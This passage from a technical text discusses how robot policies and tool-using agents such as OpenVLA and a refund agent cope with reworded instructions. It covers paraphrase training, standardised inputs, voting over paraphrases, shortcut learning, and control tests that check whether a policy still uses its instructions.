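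To make robot policies less sensitive to rewording, Li and colleagues trained them on paraphrased instructions paired with the original correct actions. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA's success rate before this training was 85.6% with the usual instructions and 47.6% with paraphrases. Afterward, it was 81.6% with the usual instructions and 83.6% with paraphrases. The same amount of training on only the usual instructions left a 32-point gap between the two, so the improvement came from the paraphrases.

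A stronger policy, OpenVLA-OFT, had less to gain. On another set of tasks, paraphrasing the instructions had lowered its success rate by 10.4 points. Training removed that gap but lowered success with the usual instructions by 3.2 points. Success on paraphrased instructions therefore rose by 7.2 points, and the repair raises average success only if more than 31% of live instructions differ from the usual wording.

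### Standard forms and voting

An operator can also change the input before it reaches the agent. For the refund agent, software could put all dates into one format and all prices into dollars. This works well when the conversion is exact, but free text is harder to standardize. Li and colleagues matched reworded instructions to the nearest instruction from training. On one set of tasks, a quarter of the rewordings that changed the sentence structure were matched to the wrong instruction.

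Replacing tool names with neutral ones is an exact conversion, and it protects an agent from misleading names. Tajdini and colleagues tested an online-shopping agent whose two actions were called "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5. After training with neutral names, the agent scored 81.0 with those names and 76.0 with "find" and "press". But when the researchers gave each action a name that suggested the other, it scored zero unless software replaced the names first.

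Voting over paraphrases is another option. The operator rewords a request several times, asks the agent about each version and uses the most common answer. For continuous actions, Li and colleagues chose the action closest to all the others. These are OpenVLA's results:

| Instructions the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| Usual instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Vote over three paraphrases | 53.2% |
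| Vote over four samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Vote over the usual instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% |

Voting did not come close to the usual instruction's score, because the policy made related mistakes on different paraphrases. If bₖ is the consistent error under wording k and εₖ is random error, the average of K actions has an expected squared error of

‖(1/K) Σ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖εₖ‖².

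More votes reduce the random part, but they reduce the consistent part only if errors under different wordings cancel out. If a refund agent is independently right 70% of the time on each of five wordings, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time on each, voting lowers this to 32%. Voting also takes longer. A similar robot policy took about three times as long to process four instructions as one, even when it processed the four together.

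### When stability comes from ignoring details

An agent can make its actions more stable by using less of its input. Suppose approval is right for 80% of refund requests. One agent reads the messages, makes the right decision 95% of the time and changes its decision on 10% of harmless rewordings (its flip rate). Another approves everything. If training maximises accuracy minus λ times the flip rate, the first agent scores 0.95 − 0.10λ and the second scores 0.80. Once λ is above 1.5, the agent that ignores the message scores higher.

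The control edits described earlier, such as moving the delivery date outside the refund window, detect this failure. An operator should run them before and after any repair, and reject a repair that makes the agent miss more of them.

Li and colleagues ran a broader control test by giving the robot the instruction for a different task while still scoring it on the original one. They calculate

language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction.

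OpenVLA's share was 97% both before and after training on paraphrases, so the policy was still using its instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's share was only 2% on tasks where the robot had to pick up a named object. When the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the original target 96% of the time, because it could infer the task from the scene. Paraphrases hardly affected its success on these tasks, but that is little evidence of how well it understands rewordings.

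Training can also replace one shortcut with another. When Tajdini and colleagues trained with a single added tool instead of inferior copies and shuffled lists, the model learned to rely on the tools' order. It was right 70.8% of the time when the correct tool came first and 16.5% of the time when a more expensive equivalent came first. Testers can detect this shortcut by swapping the order.

A test that replaces the whole instruction may not detect an agent that understands the general task but ignores one detail. This is a particular risk if some of the training paraphrases change the meaning. One of Li's co-authors checked 240 paraphrases used in the tests and judged that 32% changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. On that 32%, success fell by only 1.9 points for the policy trained on paraphrases, compared with 40.2 for the policy trained on the usual instructions.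 The paraphrase-trained policy may have learned to ignore real differences, or the co-author may have been too strict. Testing the policy on small control edits with a known right action would help determine which explanation is correct.
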